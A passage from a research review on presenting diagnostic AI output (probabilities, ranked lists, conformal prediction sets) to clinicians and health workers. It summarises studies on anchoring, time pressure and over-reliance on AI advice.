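Most of this research is about a patient reading one risk, often their own. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, explain that the project excluded studies of professional audiences, and conclude that no format is best for every purpose. A nurse comparing malaria, pneumonia and meningitis in someone else's child is doing a different task. Findings about worry, or about whether people intend to take a drug, probably apply more to the parent than to the nurse.

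Probability words are almost certainly vague in a differential diagnosis too, since research on medicines, climate reports and intelligence reports has found the same problem. According to Wintle and colleagues, weather forecasters, who learn to link particular words to particular numbers, vary as much as other people in how they translate the words when the context changes. A health worker with one day of training on a scale of probability words is unlikely to do better.

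Of the tasks studied, choosing the largest of several risks is the most like reading a differential diagnosis, but the findings on it are among the weakest. They support giving every probability in the same format, with the same denominator. That is sensible anyway, because a reader who sees "45%", "2 in 5" and "unlikely" has to convert them to one scale before comparing them.

Stating the group once and then listing counts suits a small screen: "Of 100 children like this: malaria 45, pneumonia 40 (15 have both), something else 30." The counts share one denominator, and the sentence takes only a few seconds to read aloud over a radio. Because the counts are out of 100, someone who prefers percentages can read them that way.

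## One answer, a ranked list or a set of possibilities

For the three-year-old with fever, cough and fast breathing, software can show only "malaria", a ranked list (malaria, pneumonia, something else), or the same list with percentages (45%, 40% and 30%). "Malaria" alone is wrong for 55 of 100 such children. The ranked list without percentages names both likely illnesses, but it looks the same for a child with a 90% chance of malaria and a 5% chance of pneumonia. Another option is a prediction set, a list that has one entry when uncertainty is low and several when it is high.

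Two experiments with clinicians compared displays of this kind, and their results point in nearly opposite directions.

### Probabilities for seven skin conditions

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained an image model to sort pigmented spots on the skin into seven diagnoses, some harmless and some cancerous. The model alone was right 80.3% of the time. Of the 302 raters, who came from 41 countries, just over half were certified dermatologists, a quarter were dermatologists in training and 38 were general practitioners. They diagnosed images first without help and then with one of four displays.

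| Display | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| One probability that the spot is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar past images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| The share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

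The first three displays came from the same model, so the difference lay in the presentation. A malignancy score helps someone decide whether to take a biopsy, but it doesn't show which of seven conditions the patient has. With the similar images, raters had to work out the diagnosis from the resemblance, and they opened fewer images as the test went on.

The experiment did not include a display that named only the model's top diagnosis, so it can't show that seven probabilities work better than one name. When raters changed their minds, they nearly always moved to the top diagnosis, which a single name would also have given them. The rest of the list mattered to raters who disagreed with the model. They typically kept their own diagnosis only if the model ranked it second or third, and they gave it up more often when its probability was far below that of the top diagnosis. A nurse who suspects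 pneumonia in the three-year-old could reasonably keep that diagnosis if the display showed 40% for pneumonia and 45% for malaria, but should probably reconsider if it showed 5% and 90%.

The least experienced raters gained the most. Experts gained only when they were unsure of their first diagnosis.

Tschandl and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong. They showed 155 raters cases that the model had got right, but altered its output so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The median 9.5% gain in accuracy became a 6.3% loss, and experts lost accuracy too. Users can't tell from the display alone whether the probabilities are right. The alteration presumably also pushed the true diagnosis down the list, where raters were less inclined to stick with it.

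### Five diagnoses for a scan

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each, or 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI advice. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

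| Format | GPT-4's first answer was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five with reasons | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. The figures in the last column are the most worrying for anyone designing a list, because a list should make it easier to reject a wrong first answer. Where that column gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was also wrong.

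The table overstates the case against lists, however. GPT-4 received a different instruction for each format and gave different answers, so the radiologists who saw the list also saw worse advice. The first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases for the list, five for the single diagnosis and four for the reasoning, so the last column compares small and different groups of cases. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer had an advantage. Radiologists then got 95.8% right with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. These high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in most of the cases they kept, so this comparison can't show which format is best when it is wrong. A separate analysis, which adjusted for whether each answer was right, still favoured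 the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues think that reasoning helped because radiologists could check it against what they knew, but their results only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. If they had checked the reasoning carefully, the errors would have made them at least slightly less likely to accept the diagnosis.

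The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, which takes about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The radiologists had no time limit. A community health worker has less time and can't judge an argument about scans, but can check a reason based on a bedside finding. "Pneumonia: 40 or more breaths a minute" takes two seconds to read, and the worker can count the breaths again.

### Why the two results differ

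Raters in Tschandl's skin experiment saw probabilities and used the size of the gap between them to decide whether to defer to the AI. In the radiology experiment, radiologists saw only a ranked list of five diagnoses, which GPT-4 had ordered without calculating probabilities.

The skin list was also complete, because every test image belonged to one of the seven categories. The radiologists' cases could have had almost any diagnosis, and GPT-4's list omitted the right one in four of the 20. The accuracy of Tschandl and colleagues' model fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on photographs that patients took of their own skin, which included kinds of spot that were absent from its training. The model's seven probabilities would total 100% even for a spot outside those categories.

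The studies also differed in how well they could detect a benefit. Tschandl and colleagues compared each rater's answers with the same rater's earlier ones. Spitzer and colleagues compared separate groups of 23 to 30 people, and their interval for the list extends to a gain of 9 points, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The skin raters also committed to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and the timing of advice has its own effects.

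### Why a list can look complete

Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that the radiologists may have trusted the list because five named options look like all the options. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. In the original experiment, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978, people used a fault tree to judge why a car would not start. When the experimenters removed whole branches, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The Stanford doctors in the study by Redelmeier and colleagues likewise gave too little probability to unlisted diagnoses.

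This explanation fits the radiology results, but the experiment did not test it. Radiologists who followed a wrong first answer also had four alternatives on the list. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first answer, the right diagnosis was second, so a lack of options does not explain why radiologists failed to choose it.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested incomplete lists in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They gave medical students in Berlin six simulated patients with breathlessness, and gave some of the students an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes. They designed the list to include the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and warned the students that the right diagnosis might be missing.

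| What students had | Right final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| An instruction to write down and rank their own ideas | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| A list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| A list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The incomplete list did little harm to accuracy, which fell from 49% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. Students also kept thinking beyond the list. The right diagnosis appeared among their own written ideas 66% of the time, compared with 69% for students who had the instruction but no list. However, the list raised students' confidence by about 10 points even when it was no use, and it took them longer.

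The averages give a rough estimate of how often a list must include the right diagnosis to improve accuracy. If the list includes it a share c of the time, students' expected accuracy is 75c + 43(1 − c) percent, which exceeds 49% once c is above about 19%. By that standard even a mediocre list is worth showing, but the calculation ignores the extra time and the misplaced confidence. Students also know less than working doctors, so they have more to gain from a reminder.

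The obvious remedy for a list that looks complete is to add a line such as "something else, 30%". None of these experiments tested one. The closest thing they tested was the warning that Kämmer and colleagues gave, which did not prevent the rise in confidence, so a vague line at the bottom of the screen may not either. The percentage is also hard to get right, since GPT-6 Sol never chose "none of the above" in the rheumatology cases when that was the correct answer.

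The line would be more useful if it showed how the next test could change the chance. If the three-year-old's malaria test is negative, 55 of the 100 children remain, including all 30 with something else, so the chance of something else rises to 30 in 55, or about 55%. The screen could show "Something else: 30 in 100 now, 55 in 100 if the malaria test is negative". The health worker would then have a reason to do the test and would know when to reconsider the diagnosis.

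### What the lower lines add

In the 20 radiology cases, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis first in 13 and second in three, but never third, fourth or fifth. In this small sample, the last three diagnoses on each list therefore took time to read without including the right one.

Harder cases justify longer lists. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave 20 clinicians 302 puzzling cases from a medical journal. The clinicians wrote a differential diagnosis unaided, then revised it using either search engines and reference works alone or those plus AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnosis.

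| Who made the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

With AMIE, clinicians were seven percentage points more likely than with search to have the right diagnosis somewhere on their list, but less than one point more likely to rank it first. Their lists were also longer, with a median of eight entries, compared with seven with search and six unaided. A longer list helps a hospital doctor who can order tests for every entry, but the right diagnosis in eighth place is of little use to a medic who must treat now with the supplies they carry. The clinicians also did worse with AMIE than AMIE did alone, so they must have left out some of its correct suggestions.

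The Spanish family doctors studied by Cusacovich and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Their first two diagnoses included the right one in 70.7% of consultations with the AI's list and 57.9% without it, and the gain was about the same for their first three. Their first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of consultations with the list and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same study shows that doctors can match wrong advice without following it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations. When the software's suggestions were hidden, the doctors still matched the wrong ones in 19 of 47. The same cases can mislead both people and models, so some of the radiologists who appeared to follow GPT-4's wrong answers may have reached them without its help. Spitzer and colleagues' rates do not separate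 these radiologists from those the advice influenced.

Order matters in ordinary practice as well. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and its first entry in 60.9%, so they chose a lower entry in about 23% and a diagnosis that wasn't on the list in about 16%. The visits took place on the American platform K Health in late 2022 and early 2023 (Kueper, 2023, *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*). These figures measure agreement. Because the clinicians had seen the list, the figures can't show whether it was right or merely persuasive.

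If readers mostly accept the first entry, ranking malaria above pneumonia because of a five-point difference will lead them to favor malaria more than the difference justifies. Software could put diagnoses with similar probabilities on one line: "Malaria or pneumonia, about equally likely, and possibly both." Whether a dangerous illness should move up the list regardless of its probability is a separate decision.

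Even a long list may often omit the correct diagnosis. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* reports on an older symptom checker in a Japanese hospital that listed ten diagnoses for each patient. The list included the final diagnosis for 45.1% of 381 patients, and for below 30% of those with uncommon diseases or unusual presentations. These patients were ill enough to be in hospital within a month, so they were harder to diagnose than average, but a missing diagnosis also matters most for such patients.

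### How software builds a prediction set

A fixed list of three or five has the same length for an obvious case and a baffling one. A prediction set adjusts its length so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called its coverage. The usual method, conformal prediction, needs a model that gives probabilities and some past patients whose true diagnosis is known:

- Score of a past patient = 1 − the probability the model gave to what that patient turned out to have
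- Threshold = the kth smallest score, where k = (number of past patients + 1) × coverage, rounded up
- Set for a new patient = every option for which 1 − its probability is no higher than the threshold

The method assumes that exactly one option is right, so the child's case has to use the four exclusive states (malaria only, pneumonia only, both, neither). Suppose a clinic has followed up nine earlier patients, and the model had given the correct state for each child a probability of 80%, 70%, 62%, 55%, 48%, 40%, 35%, 28% and 10%, respectively. The scores are then 0.20, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.72. The set for a new child contains every state with a probability of at least 28%.

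This works because, if the ten children are alike in every way that matters, the tenth child's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the true state. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, though a poor model produces longer sets.

For the three-year-old, with malaria only at 30%, pneumonia only at 25%, both at 15% and neither at 30%, the set is "malaria only, or neither". It leaves out pneumonia, a treatable illness with a total probability of 40%, because that probability is split between two states that each fall below the cut. Raising the coverage to 90% makes the threshold 0.90 and brings in every state of at least 10%. All four states qualify, so the set rules out nothing. Separate yes-or-no sets for each illness would avoid the splitting, but the set for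 malaria, at 45%, would probably be "yes or no".

Sets do better where only one of the options can be true. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested them on cancer classification. When the model's single best answer was wrong, the set still contained the right one 79.7% of the time. One patient's set showed that the status of HER2, a protein that guides the choice of breast cancer treatment, was still uncertain, so another test was needed.

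### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over patients. If the three-year-old's probabilities are accurate, the chance that the set contains the truth for this child is 30% + 30% = 60%. Easier cases raise the average, such as a child with a 95% chance of malaria alone, whose one-entry set is right 95% of the time. A screen that reads "80% sure it is one of these" would therefore be wrong for the three-year-old. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that even published research sometimes describes these guarantees as applying to the individual patient.

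A system can also meet a 95% average guarantee without ever listing a rare illness such as meningitis, which affects 2 in 100 of these children. Developers can build sets that limit severe errors, but they need enough severe cases to show that the limit holds. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried this on medical images. It could certify a 5% limit on severe errors overall for COVID-19 and for skin lesions, but it had too few severe cases to certify a 1% limit anywhere. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses under 1% of meningitis cases, a developer needs about 299 cases with no misses. At 2 cases per 100 children, that means following up roughly 15,000 children.

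The guarantee also holds only if new patients are like past ones. It would fail at the highland clinic where malaria is rare, just as calibration does.

The 80% coverage guarantee holds on average for any number of past patients, even nine, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage clinicians to rely on too few. The average is over all the groups of nine patients the clinic might have collected, but the clinic has only one of them. Real coverage varies from group to group around 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 points for groups of nine and about 1.3 points for groups of 1,000. With fewer than 19 past patients, the only way to guarantee 95% coverage is to list every possible diagnosis.

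Coverage is also a poor measure of whether a set is sensible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels several experts had given the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

### What people do with a set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for a fifth of a second, pick the emotion in an online comment, and classify a name in a sentence. Participants were given either no help, a list of the model's three likeliest answers, or a prediction set with the same coverage as the list of three. The researchers told participants the coverage but did not show how the model ranked the answers or the probabilities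 it gave them.

People shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown lists of three on all three tasks, averaging 59.1% versus 55.4% on the emotion task. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 entries, and helped most when they had only one entry. Accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9% when a less efficient method produced longer sets with the same coverage. Sets didn't consistently save time, and on two of the three tasks the model's single best answer was more accurate than people using the model.

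The participants weren't clinicians, and a wrong answer cost them a small part of a bonus. The trial also didn't compare a set of possibilities with a list that includes probabilities, which is the comparison that matters most for a differential diagnosis.

Hullman and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that probabilities should have the edge. A person with accurate probabilities can work out the action with the best expected result. A person with a set doesn't know which entry is likelier, and no single rule for using it is correct. Suppose the screen shows "malaria, pneumonia, meningitis" and no numbers. Several of the strategies that Hullman and colleagues describe lead to quite different care:

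- A worker who already suspects malaria sees it in the set and looks no further.
- A worker who treats every entry as equally likely puts meningitis at 33%, when it is 2%.
- A worker who prepares for the worst entry refers every such child to hospital.

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the last strategy is best for someone who knows only the set and wants to limit the worst outcome. It may suit a hospital ward with spare beds, but using it for children like this one would mean referring 98 without meningitis for every two who have it.

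They acknowledge that their critique has limits. Real people don't use probabilities in the ideal way either, and a language model's probabilities may be too poor to be more useful than a set. Clinicians in one interview study also had practical uses for sets, such as checking that the possibilities did not include a condition that would make a drug dangerous. A set works well for this if its guarantee holds for patients with the dangerous condition, not just on average across all patients.

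Software can vary the length of the list from case to case and still show probabilities, so a designer doesn't have to choose between a short list and a longer one. It would name one illness for a child with a 95% chance of malaria alone, and list malaria, pneumonia, both together and something else for the three-year-old. The short list would appear in the cases where Cresswell and colleagues found that help was most effective, and the longer one would show the probabilities that Tschandl's raters used when they disagreed with the model.

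## Anchoring on the AI's answer when time is short

The raters in Tschandl and colleagues' skin experiment gave their own diagnosis before they saw the model's probabilities. Users of diagnostic software, by contrast, often enter the findings and read "malaria 45%, pneumonia 40%" before they have formed a view, so they anchor their own judgement on the software's numbers.

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring and adjustment in 1974. People start from a figure they have seen and adjust it as they think of reasons to, and each adjustment takes effort. Suppose that software built for another district shows a 10% chance of pneumonia for the three-year-old with fever, cough and fast breathing, when the right figure is 40%. The health worker remembers several pneumonia cases from last week and moves up to 20%. Counting the breaths again would raise the estimate to 30%, and checking the clinic's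 register would raise it to 40%. A worker with thirty people waiting may stop at 20%, which is closer to the software's figure than to the right one.

Haste should strengthen anchoring on the AI's answer, because people have less time to adjust away from it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that stress narrows attention and reduces working memory, so hurried people use less of the information in front of them. But haste could instead weaken anchoring, because reading and weighing advice takes time, and a hurried worker who already has a diagnosis in mind may skip it. Experiments have found both stronger and weaker anchoring under time pressure.

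### The weight of advice

Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice:

- Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the health worker sees the child's chest drawing in and, before counting the breaths, puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%. The worker then counts the breaths and enters the number. The software shows 40%, based on the fever, cough and fast breathing but not the chest sign, which was not entered. If the worker settles on 50%, the weight of advice is (50 − 60) ÷ (40 − 60) = 0.5. Staying at 60% would give 0, and adopting the software's 40% would give 1. A worker who reacted against the software and went up to 65% would have a weight of −0.25. The formula can't be used when the initial estimate equals the advice, because it would divide by zero.

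A weight of 1 is ideal when the advice is right and the initial estimate is wrong, so a high weight is not in itself a mistake. According to research reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. People usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. In one study, general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system gave its advice a weight of about 0.54.

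### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same 20 again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

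| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those overturned answers | 19.4 | 27.8 |

An expert's estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. Experts did not abandon right answers more often when hurried, but they gave the AI more weight. When wrong advice overturned a right answer, hurried experts ended up further from the truth.

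The difference in weight is statistically significant but small. If the health worker would have said 40% and the software wrongly shows 10%, a weight of 0.48 on the software's answer gives a final estimate of 26%, and a weight of 0.54 gives 24%. The errors grew from 19.4 to 27.8 points, which looks more serious, but there were only 19 such answers in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the increase could be chance.

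The 7% understates how often wrong advice sways experts, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right. When experts moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. The AI still reduced the average error, so whether it helped depends on whether the patient's care is decided by the exact percentage or by the threshold.

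The two-week gap also complicates the result, because even an expert who ignored the AI would give a somewhat different estimate the second time. The formula Rosbach and colleagues used counts any change as at least partly a response to the advice. Estimates probably vary more when people rush, which could by itself raise the measured weight. In a regression that tracked the direction of each change, the AI's influence was also stronger under the countdown (a coefficient of 0.48, against 0.41 without it), so this variation is less likely to explain the whole effect.

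### Medicines for invented aliens

Swaroop and colleagues asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to sick aliens, a task that nobody could know beforehand. Each alien had its own symptoms and a page of rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a one-line reason. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the case. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed.

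In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers on the screen. Over-reliance on advice shown along with the puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. A rushed morning might similarly affect how a health worker uses advice on a quiet afternoon.

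The second experiment avoided the problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none at all.

| | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Accuracy, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Advice after the person's own answer | 36% | 44% | 55 | 76% |
| No AI | – | – | 44 | 51% |

When people were timed, those who saw the AI's advice immediately over-relied on it significantly more than those who answered first, whereas the order made no significant difference without a timer. This is the clearest evidence that showing the AI's answer early is a problem when people are in a hurry.

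The accuracy results are more reassuring. Hurried people with the AI scored far better than hurried people without it, whichever order they used, and accuracy did not clearly differ between the two orders. Some of the over-reliance was also fairly harmless, since it included accepting a medicine that worked but was not the best one. In a clinic, though, an inferior choice could do harm, such as treating only the malaria in a child who also has pneumonia. The puzzles also showed participants every relevant fact and a reason they could check against the rules, whereas a health worker has to gather the facts.

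### When haste reduces reliance

Other experiments partly support this. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone mission depended more on an automated aid when they were hurried, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also found more reliance under time pressure, in a task like passport control, where officers may have 40 to 70 seconds per traveller.

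Not every study finds that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) had people make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time for the initial judgement did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* describes two experiments in which time pressure made decisions worse, and an automated aid reduced the harm only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. The drone study had reported a benefit from combining time pressure with an aid, but *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* did not find one. It concludes that moderately reliable aids are of little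 value, and can even be harmful, to people who already do the task very well.

One explanation that fits most of these results is that people who are short of time stick with the answer they already have. People who see the AI's answer at the outset therefore tend to keep it, whereas Cao's participants had their own answers and didn't have time to change them. The drone and luggage studies suggest that reliability also matters, because relying on an aid is a sensible way to save time only if the aid is good.

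In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), 28 pathology experts estimating tumour cells tended to follow the AI when its wrong estimate agreed with their own wrong one. Time pressure appeared to weaken that tendency, perhaps because hurried experts had less time to notice the agreement. Their overall reliance on the AI still rose under pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55. Their confidence was almost identical with and without time pressure (3.63 and 3.65 on a five-point scale), so they don't seem to have felt that they were judging differently.

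### Whether the user or the AI should go first

The puzzle experiments suggest that software should ask for the user's diagnosis before showing its own. Research with general practitioners (GPs) appears to support the opposite order. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues gave 297 British GPs nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. A common illness could explain some of each patient's symptoms, but the correct diagnosis was less common, such as tuberculosis that looked like a chest infection.

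| When GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Never | 63% |
| Before asking the patient anything | 69% |
| After giving a preliminary diagnosis | 65% |

The early list improved accuracy, and the late one made no reliable difference. Doctors form ideas about the diagnosis within seconds of meeting a patient, and those ideas determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. By the time a late list appears, a doctor has gathered the evidence for one illness and may have skipped the question that would have revealed another. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* cites a study in which GPs who did not mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end.

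Kostopoulou and colleagues did not measure whether the GPs took in the late advice, so their trial does not show that doctors ignore it. The trial also could not rule out a modest benefit from the late list, and the results for the two lists are too close to prove that early is better than late. There is better evidence that doctors ignore advice they have to ask for. In an earlier trial the researchers cite, junior doctors looked at suggestions from a diagnostic program called Isabel in only about 2% of cases.

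The early list was also quite different from an AI's answer. It named 17 diagnoses on average, in random order and without probabilities, so the GPs had no leading diagnosis to anchor on. It widened their thinking before they had a diagnosis to defend, whereas showing "malaria 45%" at that point would narrow it. The list always included the right diagnosis, which real software can't guarantee.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Software could name the possibilities early and hold back the probabilities until the user has examined the patient. For the three-year-old, the screen might first show "Consider malaria, pneumonia, meningitis" and list a sign to check for each, such as a stiff neck for meningitis. It might show 45%, 40% and 2% once the worker has entered the examination results. None of these studies tested that sequence.

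### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared giving doctors the AI's answer before and after they gave their own. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered using ordinary references and pasted the answer in, and then the AI gave its own view. The AI could then compare the two views, list disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

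| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher overall than those who saw it second, but this difference could be chance, with an interval from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 in favour of AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would affect the patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

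The trial gives little reason to make doctors answer before they see the AI's opinion, but it wasn't designed to find such a reason. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who agreed with it did well. Anchoring on a correct answer looks like good judgement, so the harm shows only when the AI is wrong. Even in this trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in about 8% of cases after doctors saw the AI's opinion, and rose in 36%.

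Everett and colleagues found that the AI can also anchor on the doctor. They had told it to analyse each case independently of what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A health worker who types "I think it's malaria" and then reads "malaria" on the screen may take it for a second opinion when it partly repeats their own guess. Software can prevent this by generating the list before the model receives the user's guess, which takes the user no extra time.

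Evidence from outside medicine is similar. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read seven documents about a polluted water supply and wrote an essay on whether the city should accept the company's settlement. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot that had been given the documents was available at different times. Graders gave points for sound arguments and for use of the sources.

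| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| In the opening third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| In the final third only | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes the pattern reversed, though the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. Given 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started alone each found about two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them. People who started with the chatbot found hardly any more, as anchoring would predict.

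Writing an essay on water pollution is very different from assessing a sick child, and Zhi and colleagues saw no errors in the chatbot's account of the documents. But the results in the 10-minute column are a reason to be cautious about asking hurried people to work alone before they get help. Of those who got the chatbot only at the end of the 10 minutes, 38% could not use it effectively.

The studies that favour showing the AI's answer early all used AI help that was mostly or always right. Researchers found over-reliance when they gave people wrong advice and counted how many followed it. Whether it is better for a clinic to show the answer early or late depends on how often its software is wrong and how serious the mistakes are.

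### Wrong advice for trained doctors

Training might be an alternative to rearranging the screen, and it takes no time during the consultation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial among trained doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

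According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and next steps. Doctors given sound AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (interval 8 to 20). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with the errors.

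If those averages cover all six cases and the errors didn't lower scores on the three cases without them, scores on the three flawed cases were about 28 points lower. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste can't be the main cause. People can anchor on wrong advice even with plenty of time and recent training in how to resist it, so a health worker with a two-hour introduction to an app is unlikely to do better.

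The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that the course was useless. It also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It did not vary the order of the advice or the time allowed.

### What it costs to commit to a guess

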